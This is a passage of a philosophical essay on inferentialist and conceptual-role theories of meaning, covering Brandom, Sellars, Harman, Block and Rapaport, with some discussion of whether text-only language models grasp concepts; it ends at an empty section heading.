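Few of the inferences that the parrot cannot make belong to textbook logic. Brandom's examples are inferring from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, and inferring from a flash of lightning that there will soon be thunder. Brandom follows Sellars in calling these *material inferences*, which are good for reasons other than their form. The first is good because of what "west" and "east" mean. "Anna is younger than Ben, so Ben is taller than Anna" has the same form, but it is a bad inference.

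Many logicians would say that these are ordinary logical inferences with a premise left out. On their view, someone who says "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" is also assuming that if it is raining, the streets will be wet. With that premise written in, the argument has the valid form "if *p* then *q*; *p*; so *q*". Sellars, in "Inference and Meaning" (1953), calls this a "received dogma". He lists six views of material inference, and his own is that its rules are as essential to meaning as those of logic. At the far end of the list is the view that such steps are not inferences at all, only associations concealing "their intellectual nudity with stolen 'therefores'". (Sceptics about language models sometimes say much the same of a chatbot's "therefore".)

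Brandom questions whether the missing premise explains anything. A child who has never used the word "if" may look out at the rain and say that the streets will be wet. The only evidence that the child has an unspoken belief in a conditional, and grasps the logic needed to apply it, is that the child makes this inference. We might as well just credit the child with being able to make it.

He also mentions a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument and asks Achilles why it must accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows. The tortoise accepts this too, and asks the same question. However many premises Achilles adds, at some point somebody has to draw the conclusion without adding another. The puzzle shows that some inferences must be good without a further premise, but not that the inference about the rain is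 one of them. A defender of the traditional view can say that only the steps of logic need no further premise.

Brandom's main argument is that we can define logical validity in terms of material inference. Suppose we hold some words fixed, such as "and", "not" and "if". An inference is good because of its form if it is good and stays good however we replace the other words. "It is raining and it is cold, so it is raining" passes this test, but "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" fails if we change "wet" to "purple". We could also hold theological words fixed and find inferences that are good because of their theological form. Brandom says we can't define material inference in terms of logical validity, because no one could learn from a list of valid forms that rain wets streets.

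A traditional logician can agree about the list and reply that valid forms together with true conditionals yield all the inferences we want. That is correct, but it explains good inference by truth, and Brandom wants to explain truth by good inference. His definition shows that his order of explanation is possible, and the example of the child gives some reason to prefer it, but neither shows that we must adopt it.

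The examples also differ more than he admits. Anyone who agrees that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton but doubts that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh hasn't understood the words. Someone who has only seen lightning from too far away to hear it might doubt that thunder will follow, but we would usually say that they know what lightning is and have something to learn about it. Sellars and Brandom count both inferences as part of what the words mean.

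### What "if" and "not" are for

People can reason about rain and streets without logic. Brandom thinks they have logical words so that they can state the inferences they already make, a view known as *logical expressivism*. In *Articulating Reasons*, he imagines someone who calls Leo a lion and is therefore bound to accept that Leo is a mammal. The speaker can make this inference without the word "if", but needs the word to state it, as in "If Leo is a lion, then Leo is a mammal". Similarly, "not" lets speakers state that two claims conflict. Being a cephalopod rules out being a lion, and a speaker can express this by saying "If Cleo is a cephalopod, then Cleo is not a lion".

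People can then argue about the inference itself. Once Anna has said "If it's raining, the market will be wet", her brother can object that the market has a roof. On this view, logic lets people state and criticise the standards of reasoning they already use, rather than setting those standards.

Brandom finds the idea in the early work of Gottlob Frege, who founded modern logic in 1879. Frege compares "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" with its passive form. The two sentences differ in emphasis, but whatever follows from one, together with any other premises, also follows from the other. Frege said that they therefore have the same "conceptual content", and he designed his notation to express only that content. By the 1890s he had made truth the central notion of logic, which Brandom, like Dummett, regards as a step backwards.

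### Meaning by exclusion

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom works out how much of a sentence's meaning one can recover from what it rules out. Two claims are *incompatible* when commitment to one removes entitlement to the other. Entailment then has a simple definition: *p* entails *q* when everything incompatible with *q* is incompatible with *p*. If *I(p)* is the set of claims incompatible with *p*, this amounts to

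*I(q)* ⊆ *I(p)*

A claim is more informative the more it excludes. Suppose we can make six claims about a surface that is the same all over, and one of them, "colourless", excludes the other five.

| The surface is | This excludes its being |
|---|---|
| coloured | colourless |
| red | green, colourless |
| crimson | green, colourless, scarlet |
| scarlet | green, colourless, crimson |
| green | red, crimson, scarlet, colourless |

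"Crimson" excludes everything that "red" excludes, so "crimson" entails "red". "Red" entails "coloured" because it excludes "colourless", the only claim that "coloured" excludes. "Crimson", "scarlet" and "green" entail "coloured" for the same reason. But "red" doesn't entail "crimson", because "crimson" excludes "scarlet" and "red" doesn't. This is the right result, since a red surface may be scarlet.

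Negation can be defined from the same table. Brandom takes "not red" to be the weakest claim that conflicts with "red", so every claim that conflicts with "red" entails "not red". Since "green" and "colourless" both entail "not red", it can exclude only what they both exclude. Those claims are "red", "crimson" and "scarlet", as we would expect.

The table also shows that what a sentence entails depends on what else people can say. In a language without the word "scarlet", "red" and "crimson" would exclude the same claims, so by the definition each would entail the other. The method therefore needs a language with enough contrasts, and one can't work out what a sentence means from that sentence alone. Brandom accepts this but maintains that one can still calculate the meanings of complicated sentences from those of simpler ones. Fermüller and Hafner (2022) object in *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility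 Semantics* that he relies on an assumption that doesn't fit the uses he intends.

According to Brandom's 2025 *Handout for Lecture 1 Reasoning and Representing*, two states of the world are incompatible when they are not possible together, and two claims are incompatible when a speaker can't be entitled to both. A surface can't be red and green all over, whether or not anyone is talking about it. A careless speaker can still claim that it is both, but can't be entitled to both claims.

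### Words inside sentences, and the word "true"

Only whole sentences can be premises or conclusions, so a word like "Paris" has no inferential role on its own. Brandom gives such words a content indirectly, by asking what happens to an inference when speakers substitute one expression for another.

We may infer "The capital of France is crowded" from "Paris is crowded", and vice versa. Replacing "crowded" with "inhabited" gives "Paris is inhabited", which follows from "Paris is crowded" but doesn't imply it, since a town with one resident is inhabited but not crowded. Brandom uses this difference to distinguish *singular terms*, which are names and other expressions for a particular thing, from *predicates*. Substitutions of singular terms work in both directions, while substitutions of predicates may work in only one.

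On Brandom's account, "The capital of France is Paris" states that speakers may exchange "Paris" for "the capital of France", just as a sentence with "if" states an inference. To say that the two expressions refer to the same city is another way of stating that permission. The exchange can fail in reports of beliefs, which Brandom deals with separately. If Anna thinks the capital of France is Lyon, she may believe that Paris is crowded without believing that the capital of France is crowded.

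He also argues that replacing one name with another can't work in only one direction. Suppose speakers could always replace "Paris" with its Roman name, "Lutetia", but couldn't always do the reverse. From "Paris is not crowded" they could infer "Lutetia is not crowded". So if Lutetia is crowded, Paris must be crowded too, which means speakers can also go from "Lutetia" to "Paris". The argument assumes that speakers can replace "Paris" in every sentence that contains it, including those with "not". They can't replace "crowded" with "inhabited" in every sentence. "Paris is crowded" implies "Paris is inhabited", but "not" reverses the inference, so "Paris is not inhabited" implies "Paris is not crowded".

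Brandom explains the words "true" and "refers" by *anaphora*, the relation between a pronoun and the earlier words from which it takes its content. In "Anna bought a bicycle, and it is green", "it" takes its content from "a bicycle". He adapts a proposal by Dorothy Grover, Joseph Camp and Nuel Belnap that "That is true" works like a pronoun for a whole sentence. If Anna says "I am hungry" and her brother answers "That is true", he has claimed that Anna is hungry. If he had repeated her words, he would have been talking about himself. "True" is even more useful when a speaker can't repeat the words, as in "Everything the witness said is true". Similarly, the phrase "the man Anna referred to as 'the doctor'" picks out whoever Anna was talking about, even if the speaker knows that the man is a plumber.

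Anaphora also makes pointing useful in arguments. If someone points at a passing car and says "That is red", they need a way to keep talking about the same car after it has gone, such as the "it" in "So it is coloured".

Most theorists say that an inference is good if it never leads from truth to falsehood, so they need an account of truth first. Brandom accepts the principle but uses it to explain truth in terms of inference. We begin by treating some inferences as good and others as bad, and "true" is a word for what the good ones preserve. This is a plausible account of what people do with the words "true" and "refers". A critic who wants to know what connects "Paris" with one particular city will feel that Brandom has answered a different question.

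### Seeing red, and stopping the car

People make some claims without inferring them from other claims. For example, someone looks at a ball and says "The ball is red". Someone who decides "I shall open my umbrella" then opens it, which is an action, not a claim. Brandom calls these transitions between language and the rest of the world *language entry* and *language exit* moves. Inferentialists split into three camps over these moves.

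- *Weak inferentialism* holds that a claim must have inferential connections if it is to have conceptual content, but it may need something else as well.
- *Strong inferentialism* holds that inferential connections are enough, provided that we count entry and exit transitions among them.
- *Hyper-inferentialism* holds that connections between one claim and another are enough.

Brandom says he holds the strong view. The circumstances for using a word like "red" include seeing things, which an account limited to sentences would leave out. Entry transitions alone aren't enough either, as the parrot and the wand show. He calls the combined account inferential because anyone who uses "red" endorses a step from the circumstances in which it is right to say it to the consequences of saying it. The circumstances don't have to be claims. When a driver sees a red light, says "It's red" and stops, the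 content of what she says depends on both the step from seeing the light to speaking and the step from speaking to braking.

A text-only model is close to the parrot's opposite. It can usually state that red things are coloured and not green, but it has never responded to anything red. This need not matter to a hyper-inferentialist, but a strong inferentialist would say that something is missing, at least if the question is whether the model itself has the concept of red.

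Simonelli (2023), in *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, argues that strong inferentialism is circular. Its rule for applying the word "red" to what we see would be something like "anyone who sees a red ball is entitled to say 'The ball is red'". This rule uses the concept of red, which it was supposed to explain, to specify when it applies. By contrast, a rule for inferring one claim from others mentions only sentences. For example, anyone entitled to "The ball is red" and "The cube is pink" is entitled to "The ball is darker than the cube".

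Simonelli thinks that Brandom's theory is really hyper-inferentialist, despite its label, and that perception can enter it through inferences people make about one another. If a red ball is in front of Anna in good light, her brother may infer that she sees that it is red. Her seeing the ball then enters the theory as the topic of a claim.

How damaging the circle is depends on what the theory is for. Someone who only wants to describe how English speakers use "red" may use the word in the description. Simonelli replies that inferentialists also promise to explain what the concept is. They might try to describe the relevant situations without using the concept, by saying that speakers respond to light of certain wavelengths. After all, a photocell can respond to red light without having any concepts. But many mixtures of wavelengths look red, and it is hard to see what they have in common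 except that people see them as red.

Even if Simonelli is right, it doesn't follow that text-only models can have linguistic meaning. He reads Sellars as a hyper-inferentialist about the content of concepts who still gives entry and exit transitions a role in metasemantics, the explanation of how words come to have that content. On this reading, the meaning of "red" includes no rule about looking at balls, but speakers may still have to look at balls for the word to have that meaning.

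### Reasons that a further premise can defeat

In *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*, published three decades after *Making It Explicit*, Hlobil and Brandom start from the fact that most everyday reasons can fail when more information comes in. Brandom had long used the example of a dry match, which will light if someone strikes it, but not if it is in a strong electromagnetic field. If it is also inside a cage that shields it from the field, it will light, but not if there is no oxygen. We could protect the original inference by adding "other things being equal", but Brandom doubts that anyone could list everything the phrase covers. He takes the phrase as a sign that a further premise may defeat the inference.

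The definition of entailment by exclusion can't represent such reasons. "It is a cat" is a good reason for "It has four legs". But "It has lost a leg" is incompatible with having four legs and compatible with being a cat. The conclusion therefore excludes something that the premise doesn't, so the definition counts the inference as bad. Adding premises can also only exclude more claims, so it can never undo an entailment.

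Hlobil and Brandom therefore start with a record of which groups of claims support which others. In this record, "It is a cat" can support "It has four legs" even though "It is a cat" and "It has lost a leg" together do not. The content of a claim is the difference it makes to the record, both as a premise and as a conclusion. They then add logical words by rules. For example, a set of premises supports "If A, then B" exactly when those premises together with A support B.

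This leads to a surprise about chains of reasoning. Suppose that we may always chain inferences together, so that anything a claim supports can serve as a further premise and then drop out. Then:

1. "It is a cat" supports "It has four legs".
2. "It is a cat", "It has four legs" and "It has lost a leg" together support "It has four legs", because a claim always supports itself.
3. By the rule for "if", "It is a cat" and "It has four legs" support "If it has lost a leg, it has four legs".
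4. Since being a cat already supports having four legs, chaining lets us drop that premise, and "It is a cat" alone supports "If it has lost a leg, it has four legs".
5. By the rule for "if" again, "It is a cat" and "It has lost a leg" support "It has four legs".

This is the inference that was supposed to fail. Hlobil and Brandom keep the rule for "if" and give up the general rule that inferences can be chained. That is a serious loss, since long arguments depend on chaining. But chaining still works in subjects like mathematics, where adding a premise never defeats a proof, and their logic keeps every logical truth of classical logic. Outside such subjects, knowing what "cat" means includes knowing that an accident can defeat the inference from "it's a cat" to "it has four legs", and that black fur can't.

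## Brandom: why inference depends on commitments and norms

People often fail to draw inferences they should draw, and draw others they shouldn't. A gambler who agrees that a roulette wheel is fair may still conclude, after five reds in a row, that black is due. The gambler is wrong, because anyone who calls the wheel fair ought to accept that the last five spins make no difference to the next one. If the meaning of "fair" depended on what gamblers tend to conclude from it, this inference would be part of the meaning, and the gambler would be right. When Brandom identifies the content of a claim with its inferential role, he means the inferences that speakers ought to make. He therefore has to explain where this "ought" comes from.

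Peregrin (2014), in *Inferentialism*, compares words with chess pieces. Unlike a hammer, which has a use, a rook has a role that it gets from rules. Any piece of wood becomes a rook once players subject it to the rules for rooks, and a beginner who moves it diagonally makes an illegal move without changing what a rook is. Peregrin likes the comparison because he finds nothing mysterious about chess, but finds it very mysterious how a mind could tie a sound to a thing. However, chess players can read the rules in a language they already understand, while the rules that give words their meaning can't all be stated in a language that speakers already understand.

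### Rules that need rules, and patterns that fit anything

In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom uses a regress argument from Wittgenstein to argue that using a word correctly can't always mean obeying a stated rule. People can misapply a stated rule. In Wittgenstein's example, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and after 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, convinced that this is what the teacher asked for. The teacher can explain that "add 2" means writing every second number, but the pupil may misapply that as well. If only a further rule can settle how to apply a rule, then that rule needs another, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise describes a similar regress, in which the tortoise keeps asking for another premise. Kant had already noticed that applying rules takes a skill that no further rule can supply.

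Perhaps, then, following a rule is no more than behaving in a regular pattern. Brandom calls this view *regularism*, and objects that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many patterns. Suppose a pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 34. By the formula 2*n*, the fifth number should have been 10. But consider the formula

2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)

The formula gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four numbers, because one of the brackets is zero each time, and 10 + 24 = 34 for the fifth. The pupil has kept to this pattern perfectly. Some formula would fit any number the pupil might have written, so if we have only the behaviour to determine which pattern applies, nothing counts as a mistake. The same is true of words. A child who has called fifty dogs "dog", and then calls a fox "dog", has departed from the pattern of using the word only for dogs but kept to the pattern of using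 it for dogs and foxes.

2*n* is the simpler formula, which gives us a reason to choose it over the other patterns, but not a reason to call a departure from it a mistake. For example, nobody thought Uranus had made a mistake when it strayed from the orbit astronomers had calculated.

Horwich, who explains meaning by regularities of use, has a better reply. He can include what speakers are disposed to do as well as what they have done so far. The difficulty is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If a woman reliably calls foxes "dogs" at dusk, and her dispositions set the standard, then her word "dog" is true of foxes at dusk. Horwich can answer that only dispositions in favourable conditions count, but he then has to say which conditions are favourable without describing them as the ones in which speakers get things right. Brandom hasn't shown that this is impossible, so his argument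 is weaker against Horwich than against someone who looks only at past behaviour. (Whether language models do more than conform to regularities is a dispute of its own.)

### Right and wrong in practice

Brandom concludes that the rules people state must rest on norms they follow without stating them. Small children, for example, correct one another's grammar before they have heard of grammar. A norm is *implicit in a practice* when the participants treat some moves as correct and others as incorrect, whether or not they can state the norm.

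Brandom imagines a community in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show the right kind of leaf. Nobody has stated this rule, but the others beat anyone who goes in without a leaf. A regularist could describe this as a disposition to beat certain people. But then anyone the community tends to beat has broken the norm, so it can never beat someone by mistake. Brandom therefore says that breaking the norm makes it *right* for the others to punish, whether or not they do.

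The punishment may also be a change in what the offender is allowed to do. Instead of beating someone who enters without a leaf, the community may bar them from the weekly festival. A penalty of this kind depends on other norms, in this case about who may attend. Penalties in conversation are mostly of this kind. In the fable, the villagers punish the boy who cried wolf by no longer treating his cries as a reason to come running.

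### Keeping score

As Brandom puts it, a speaker who makes a claim uses her authority to make herself responsible. She undertakes a *commitment*, which binds her to the claim and its consequences. She also needs *entitlement*, the standing to make the claim, which others can challenge and she can defend or lose. Someone who states a guess as fact is committed to it without being entitled to it. A detective who has all the evidence against the butler but hasn't yet put it together is entitled to conclude that he did it, though she isn't yet committed to that conclusion.

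People can undertake commitments without knowing it. Brandom compares this to an old British practice in which a man enlisted by accepting a shilling from a recruiting officer. Some recruiters slipped the coin to drunken men in taverns, who learned the next morning that they had enlisted. Similarly, anyone who calls an animal a dog is committed to its being a mammal, even if they have never thought about it.

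Peregrin explains why a practice of giving and asking for reasons needs both inference and incompatibility. Speakers can give reasons only if some claims support others, and they can ask for reasons only if they can challenge what someone has said, most basically by making a claim that conflicts with it. Brandom defines incompatibility in terms of commitment and entitlement, and he explains inference in the same terms. A speaker committed to "Rex is a dog" is also committed to "Rex is a mammal". Some inferences pass on only entitlement. A speaker entitled to say that the barometer is falling is normally entitled to say that it will rain, but she hasn't committed herself to that claim.

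*Scorekeeping* is keeping track of everyone's commitments and entitlements, including one's own. Brandom adapts the idea from David Lewis, who compared a conversation to a baseball game. Suppose Ann is telling Ben about Rex, an animal he has never seen, while Cara listens. Ben's score might change as follows.

| Move | Whose score | Committed to | Entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann says "Rex is a dog" | Ann | dog, mammal | dog, mammal |
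| Ann says "Rex lays eggs" | Ann | dog, mammal, lays eggs | neither "dog" nor "lays eggs"; "mammal" only if she has other grounds |
| Ann says "No, those were the hen's eggs" | Ann | dog, mammal | dog, mammal |
| Cara says "Rex is a dog" | Cara | dog, mammal | dog, mammal, on Ann's authority |

Ben adds "Rex is a mammal" to Ann's score although she hasn't said it. He also assumes that she is entitled to what she says, as people generally do until they have a reason to doubt it. Without this default nobody could begin, because each claim would need a defence, and that defence would be another claim that needed defending.

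The remark about eggs conflicts with "Rex is a dog", but not with "Rex is a mammal", since platypuses are mammals and lay eggs. Ann is still committed to both conflicting claims, and each commitment removes her entitlement to the other. "Rex is a mammal" is in doubt only because she inferred it from "Rex is a dog".

In the table, Ann resolves the conflict by withdrawing the claim about eggs. She could instead withdraw "Rex is a dog" and explain that Rex is a platypus. Ben would then keep "Rex is a mammal" on her score, but for a new reason. Or she could deny that the claims conflict and argue with Ben about dogs. If she does none of these, she remains committed to everything she has said, but Ben will no longer treat her claims as reasons to believe anything about Rex.

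Cara hasn't seen Rex either. If a neighbour asks how she knows he is a dog, she can refer the neighbour to Ann. If Ann turns out to have no good grounds, Cara loses her entitlement too, unless she has grounds of her own. But she can't hand her commitment over to Ann. She committed herself to the claim by repeating it, so if Rex is a platypus, both of them were wrong.

Unlike a baseball game, a conversation has no official scorer, and everyone keeps their own score. If Ann believes that some dogs lay eggs, then by her own score she has not contradicted herself, and Ben's objection will puzzle her. For Brandom, understanding what someone says means knowing what it commits them to, what would entitle them to it and what is incompatible with it. This helps with a problem for any theory on which meaning depends on inference. Because Ann and Ben have different beliefs, they will draw different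 conclusions from the same sentence, so it may seem that they never quite mean the same thing. On Brandom's account, they can communicate as long as each can keep track of the difference.

### When everyone is wrong

When Ben treats Ann as committed to something, he has a *normative attitude*. The commitment itself is a *normative status*. Brandom holds that there were no such statuses until people began to take these attitudes toward one another. But a status can't be just whatever someone's attitude makes it, because Ann is committed to Rex's being a mammal even if neither she nor Ben notices. Brandom also points out that we appraise an assertion by asking both whether the speaker was entitled to make it and whether it is true. These questions can have different answers, since a careful witness can be entitled to a false claim.

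Some philosophers take Wittgenstein's remarks on rules to show, roughly, that the community sets the standard of correctness. Brandom calls this an *I–we* account because it compares the individual with the community as a whole. He objects that it makes the community infallible. If everyone agreed that the sun goes round the earth, nobody who said so could be wrong. He also objects that the account treats the community as if it could assess anything, when only its members can do that.

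His own account is *I–thou*, and concerns one scorekeeper's relation to another. *Making It Explicit* treats assertions primarily as claims to knowledge, a point that *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity* emphasizes. Philosophers have traditionally held that knowledge requires belief, justification and truth. To say that Ann *knows* that Rex is a dog, Ben has to attribute to her a commitment to that claim and an entitlement to it, and undertake the same commitment himself. His own endorsement of the claim takes the place of the truth condition. From his perspective, then, what Ann takes to be true can differ from what is true. He can draw the same distinction about his own past opinions, and about an opinion that everybody holds. All scorekeepers share this distinction, though they disagree about which claims are true and which are only taken to be true.

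Brandom supports this with an argument about content, which we can apply to Rex. The claim "Nobody has ever heard of Rex" is incompatible with "Everyone agrees that Rex is a dog" but compatible with "Rex is a dog". Claims that exclude different things differ in content, so people who call Rex a dog aren't saying that everyone agrees, even if everyone does.

This shows that the members of a community can make sense of the idea that they are all mistaken, but not what makes them mistaken when they are. According to *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity*, that explanation is best left to the conceptual realism of Brandom's later work, which holds that states of the world can be incompatible just as claims can. Being a dog would then rule out laying eggs even if all of us thought otherwise. This view is sensible, but it gives social practice a smaller role. Our attitudes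 make us answerable to the facts about dogs, and those facts determine whether we are right. Brandom can reply that he always allowed for this, since the practices he describes include looking at things and handling them as well as talking.

A community can also adopt a word with bad rules. Peregrin recounts a puzzle by the logician Arthur Prior, who invented the connective "tonk". One rule lets speakers infer "A tonk B" from A, and another lets them infer B from "A tonk B". Together, the rules let anyone who accepts that Rex is a dog prove that the moon is made of cheese. Prior concluded that rules of inference can't give a word its meaning. Nuel Belnap replied that only some rules can. Under the test he proposed, a new logical word must not allow any new inferences between sentences that don't contain it.

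Brandom accepts the test for logical words but not for others, because useful new scientific concepts often connect old claims in new ways. He discusses Dummett's example of "Boche", an insult from the First World War. People applied the word to any German and inferred from it that the person was cruel. Anyone who uses the word is committed to inferring "cruel" from "German", however friendly they feel towards particular Germans. Once someone states this inference as "If he is German, then he is cruel", others can ask for reasons. A speaker who rejects the inference has to give up the word, even if everyone else keeps using it.

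### Whether the regress comes back

Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, argues that Brandom fails to escape his own dilemma. He tries to avoid both stated rules and mere regularities by using normative words, such as "correct", for something implicit in practice. The hut example gives some support to her charge. Whether a man without a leaf has broken a norm depends on whether it would be right to punish him. Whether punishing him would be right presumably depends on whether it would be right to object to those who did, and so on. We needed norms because every rule seemed to require another rule, but norms seem to lead to the same regress. If we end it by saying that people simply do object, we are back with regularism.

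Brandom can reply that only one of these regresses would prevent anyone from acting. If Ben had to consult a rule before applying a rule, he could never start. But he can object to Ann's remark about eggs without first assessing his own objection, and somebody may question it later if there is a reason to. Default entitlement works the same way, and this arrangement explains well enough how people can follow norms they have never stated.

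It doesn't explain what makes Ben's objection correct. Brandom accepts that norms can be explained only by other norms. In the last chapter of *Making It Explicit* he argues that one can't identify a community's norms by describing its behaviour in non-normative terms. Anyone who interprets the people at the hut as bound by a norm is already keeping score on them, and relies on his or her own sense of what is correct. Hattiangadi's dilemma therefore remains for anyone who hoped to build norms out of something else, though Brandom says he never hoped to.

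Jürgen Habermas raised a related doubt about whether a scorekeeper takes part in a conversation or only observes and interprets it. Brandom takes up the question in his reply, *Facts norms and normative facts*. An observer may notice that Ann has contradicted herself and say nothing, but if Ben asks her about it, she owes him an answer.

Some critics think that a theory that starts from norms explains too little. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* counts the opening chapter among the least satisfactory parts of *Making It Explicit*. That is a serious complaint, because the book tries to use social norms to explain what other theories explain through representation. Still, the theory isn't circular merely because it starts from norms. An account of money that starts from promises can be good even if it leaves promises unexplained. The norm about the hut doesn't presuppose that anyone's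 words mean anything, so Brandom can use norms of that kind to explain meaning.

The origin of norms is harder to explain. Sellars described how a child joins a practice that already exists. At first she only responds to training, while her parents, who know the norms, encourage some of her utterances and discourage others. Later she can criticise what other people say, and finally what she says herself. This account is plausible for children with such parents, but it can't explain the first speakers, who had nobody to train them.

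### Whether assertion is the centre of language

Wittgenstein compared language to an old city that had grown up without a plan. Brandom answers that the city has a downtown, which consists of making claims and giving reasons for them. He even denies that Wittgenstein's imaginary builders have a language. One calls "Slab!" and the other brings a slab, but neither can make a claim, so Brandom thinks their calls are only signals.

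In *'Yo!' and 'Lo!'* (2009), Quill Kukla and Mark Lance think that philosophers, including Brandom, have given assertion far too much importance. They classify speech acts by who can be entitled to perform them and whom they bind. Assertion is unusual in being impersonal on both counts. Cara can take over Ann's claim that Rex is a dog, and anyone can use it. By contrast, only an officer can order her soldiers to stand to attention, and the order binds only them.

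"Lo, a rabbit!" expresses the speaker's own seeing of the rabbit, though anyone may use the information. If Ann says it while Cara has her back turned, Cara can then say that there is a rabbit, but she can't say "Lo, a rabbit!" herself. "Yo, Ben!" calls on one person to respond. Kukla and Lance argue that a language needs such calls if its speakers are to hold one another to anything. When the neighbour asks how Cara knows about Rex, Cara has to answer because the question is addressed to her.

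Brandom's defence is that other speech acts get their content from assertion. To understand the order "Shut the door", one has to know what it is for the door to be shut, which means knowing what follows from the claim that it is shut. This is a good reason to think that every language must include assertions, but not to think that a language could consist of assertions alone, or that people could make assertions without ever calling on anyone or reporting what they saw. Kukla and Lance can agree with Brandom about where the content of an order comes from and still argue that his scorekeepers depend on acts that his model neglects. Brandom could add those acts to his model without changing his account of content, but he would have to concede that they and assertion depend on each other equally.

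## Conceptual role as a pattern inside the head or the machine

Someone who adds up a restaurant bill on a napkin uses symbols without telling anyone anything. In *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics* (1987), the philosopher Gilbert Harman takes using symbols to calculate to be more basic than using them to communicate. In his view, words get their meaning from the thoughts they express, and thoughts get their content from the concepts that make them up. A concept gets its content from its role in a person's psychology, which includes perception, reasoning and the decisions that lead to action.

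*Conceptual role semantics* is the view that a representation gets its content from its causal or functional relations to other representations in the same system. On this view, content is a role, as Brandom holds, and words get their content from thoughts, as Searle holds. But a thinker's thoughts can have content without a community that holds her to anything.

Harman's treatment of the word "and" shows how he differs from Brandom. He uses nearly the same rules for it as Gentzen did, but he takes them to describe a person's psychology. Someone who accepts *p* and also accepts *q* is strongly disposed to accept "*p* and *q*" when she considers it, unless she gives up *p* or *q*.

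### What one symbol does to another

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes such a role for a symbol in the brain. He supposes that people think in an internal language, which he writes in capitals, and that someone's brain contains the sentence "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". The arrow means "if … then" if the sentence has effects like these, other things being equal:

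- Together with "FELIX IS A CAT", it tends to produce "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL".
- Together with "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL", it tends to prevent "FELIX IS A CAT" and to produce "FELIX IS NOT A CAT".
- Together with the question "IS FELIX AN ANIMAL?", it tends to start a search for "FELIX IS A CAT".

The description mentions only what causes what, so it could apply to a machine. It also leaves out most of a symbol's effects. Block compares this to the role of herring in cooking, which doesn't include the fact that herring sometimes amuse penguins. Similarly, a happy thought may be good for someone's health, but that effect isn't part of the thought's content.

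Block supports the theory with an example from his first physics course. He never learned definitions of "force", "mass" and "momentum" in words he already knew. He learned how the new terms relate to one another and how to use them to calculate the right numbers, and that seems to have been enough to understand them.

Searle holds that thoughts have original intentionality because of the brain's causal powers, and that a machine would need equivalent powers. Block answers that if conceptual roles explain our intentionality, a machine with the same roles automatically has those equivalent powers. His answer depends on whether conceptual roles do explain our intentionality, but it offers an explanation of original intentionality, while Searle says only where it occurs.

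### Whether the role stops at the skin

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Block imagines that his trousers are on fire, and that the same is happening to his double on Twin Earth. Each thinks "Luckily I am standing in front of a pool of water" and jumps in. The two heads are alike inside, so the symbols have the same roles in both, but Block is thinking about water and his double is thinking about XYZ.

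He concludes that meaning has two factors. Conceptual role, which lies entirely inside the head, explains why both men jump. Reference explains why their thoughts are about different liquids. Two thoughts can also have the same reference but different conceptual roles. If Ned Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over," both thoughts are about him, but if he believes he is Napoleon, only the first will make him leap aside.

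Block thinks a word's conceptual role determines how it refers but not what it refers to, and he leaves open what fixes the reference. If we learned that Moses did nothing the Bible describes and was a travelling fig merchant who made up the stories, we would say that Moses hadn't done those things, not that he never existed. That reaction is part of the name's role in our thinking, and it shows that we treat names as referring through a causal history rather than a description.

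Harman's theory has only one factor, because his conceptual roles extend into the world. The role of "red" includes the perception of red things, much as Brandom's inferential roles include entry transitions. Block calls such roles "long-armed" and doubts that they offer a real alternative to his own two-factor theory. Suppose an astronaut from Earth lands in a sea on Twin Earth and radios home "Surrounded by water". He sees and touches XYZ, so if the role of "water" depended on what he perceives now, his message would be true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, and says that the role involves whatever the astronaut *normally* uses the word for. For people who can't tell an elm from a beech, Harman adds the role that "elm" has in the minds of experts. Block replies that the part of the role outside the body then serves as a theory of reference, and that separating it from the part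 inside gives his own theory.

I think Block is right that little separates the two theories of human meaning. His version is more convenient for discussing language models, because we can ask whether a text-only model has the first factor without settling whether it has the second.

### Rapaport's symbols for things

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, thinks relations among symbols are enough for understanding if some of the symbols stand for things in the world. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (2025), he uses "syntax" more broadly than usual, to mean all the relations among items inside a system, so conceptual role semantics is a theory of syntax in his sense.

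Rapaport extends this kind of theory to relations between words and things, which seem to lie outside it. When someone sees a hamburger, the brain forms an internal representative of it, which Rapaport calls an "avatar". The brain can then connect the word "hamburger" with the avatar, and since both are patterns of firing neurons, the connection is between symbols. Rapaport calls the result "syntactic semantics" and uses it to reject Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. In his account, the man in the Chinese room is only the processor, which could just as well run a program for arithmetic. He argues that the process of carrying out the rules understands Chinese, provided that the rules include the right symbols.

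Searle would say that an avatar is another shape whose meaning the man doesn't know. Rapaport can answer that a neuron doesn't know what its firing means either. That reply is fair, but it doesn't explain what makes one pattern the avatar of a hamburger and another the avatar of a pizza. The natural answer is that hamburgers cause the first pattern, which brings back Block's second factor.

In 2025 Rapaport argued that language models had symbols for words but none for the things that words name, and so lacked the kind of syntax that understanding needs. He thought training on images as well as text could supply it. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, still concludes that current models lack many of the features required for human intelligence. He lists eighteen requirements and thinks models meet some of them, but he finds others missing, including an organised model of the world, plans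 of their own and a concern for truth. He says that even if models form some kind of world model during training, it isn't clear that they use it.

Parts of the list have dated quickly, as Rapaport warned they might. A system that works largely by itself for a week on a genomics problem is carrying out plans in the relevant sense. Pictures of hamburgers produce internal states in a model that accepts photographs, and the model relates those states to the word "hamburger". These states look like avatars by his definition, if crude ones. His objection about whether models use what they represent is stronger, and experiments can test it.

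### Stamps, colours and translation

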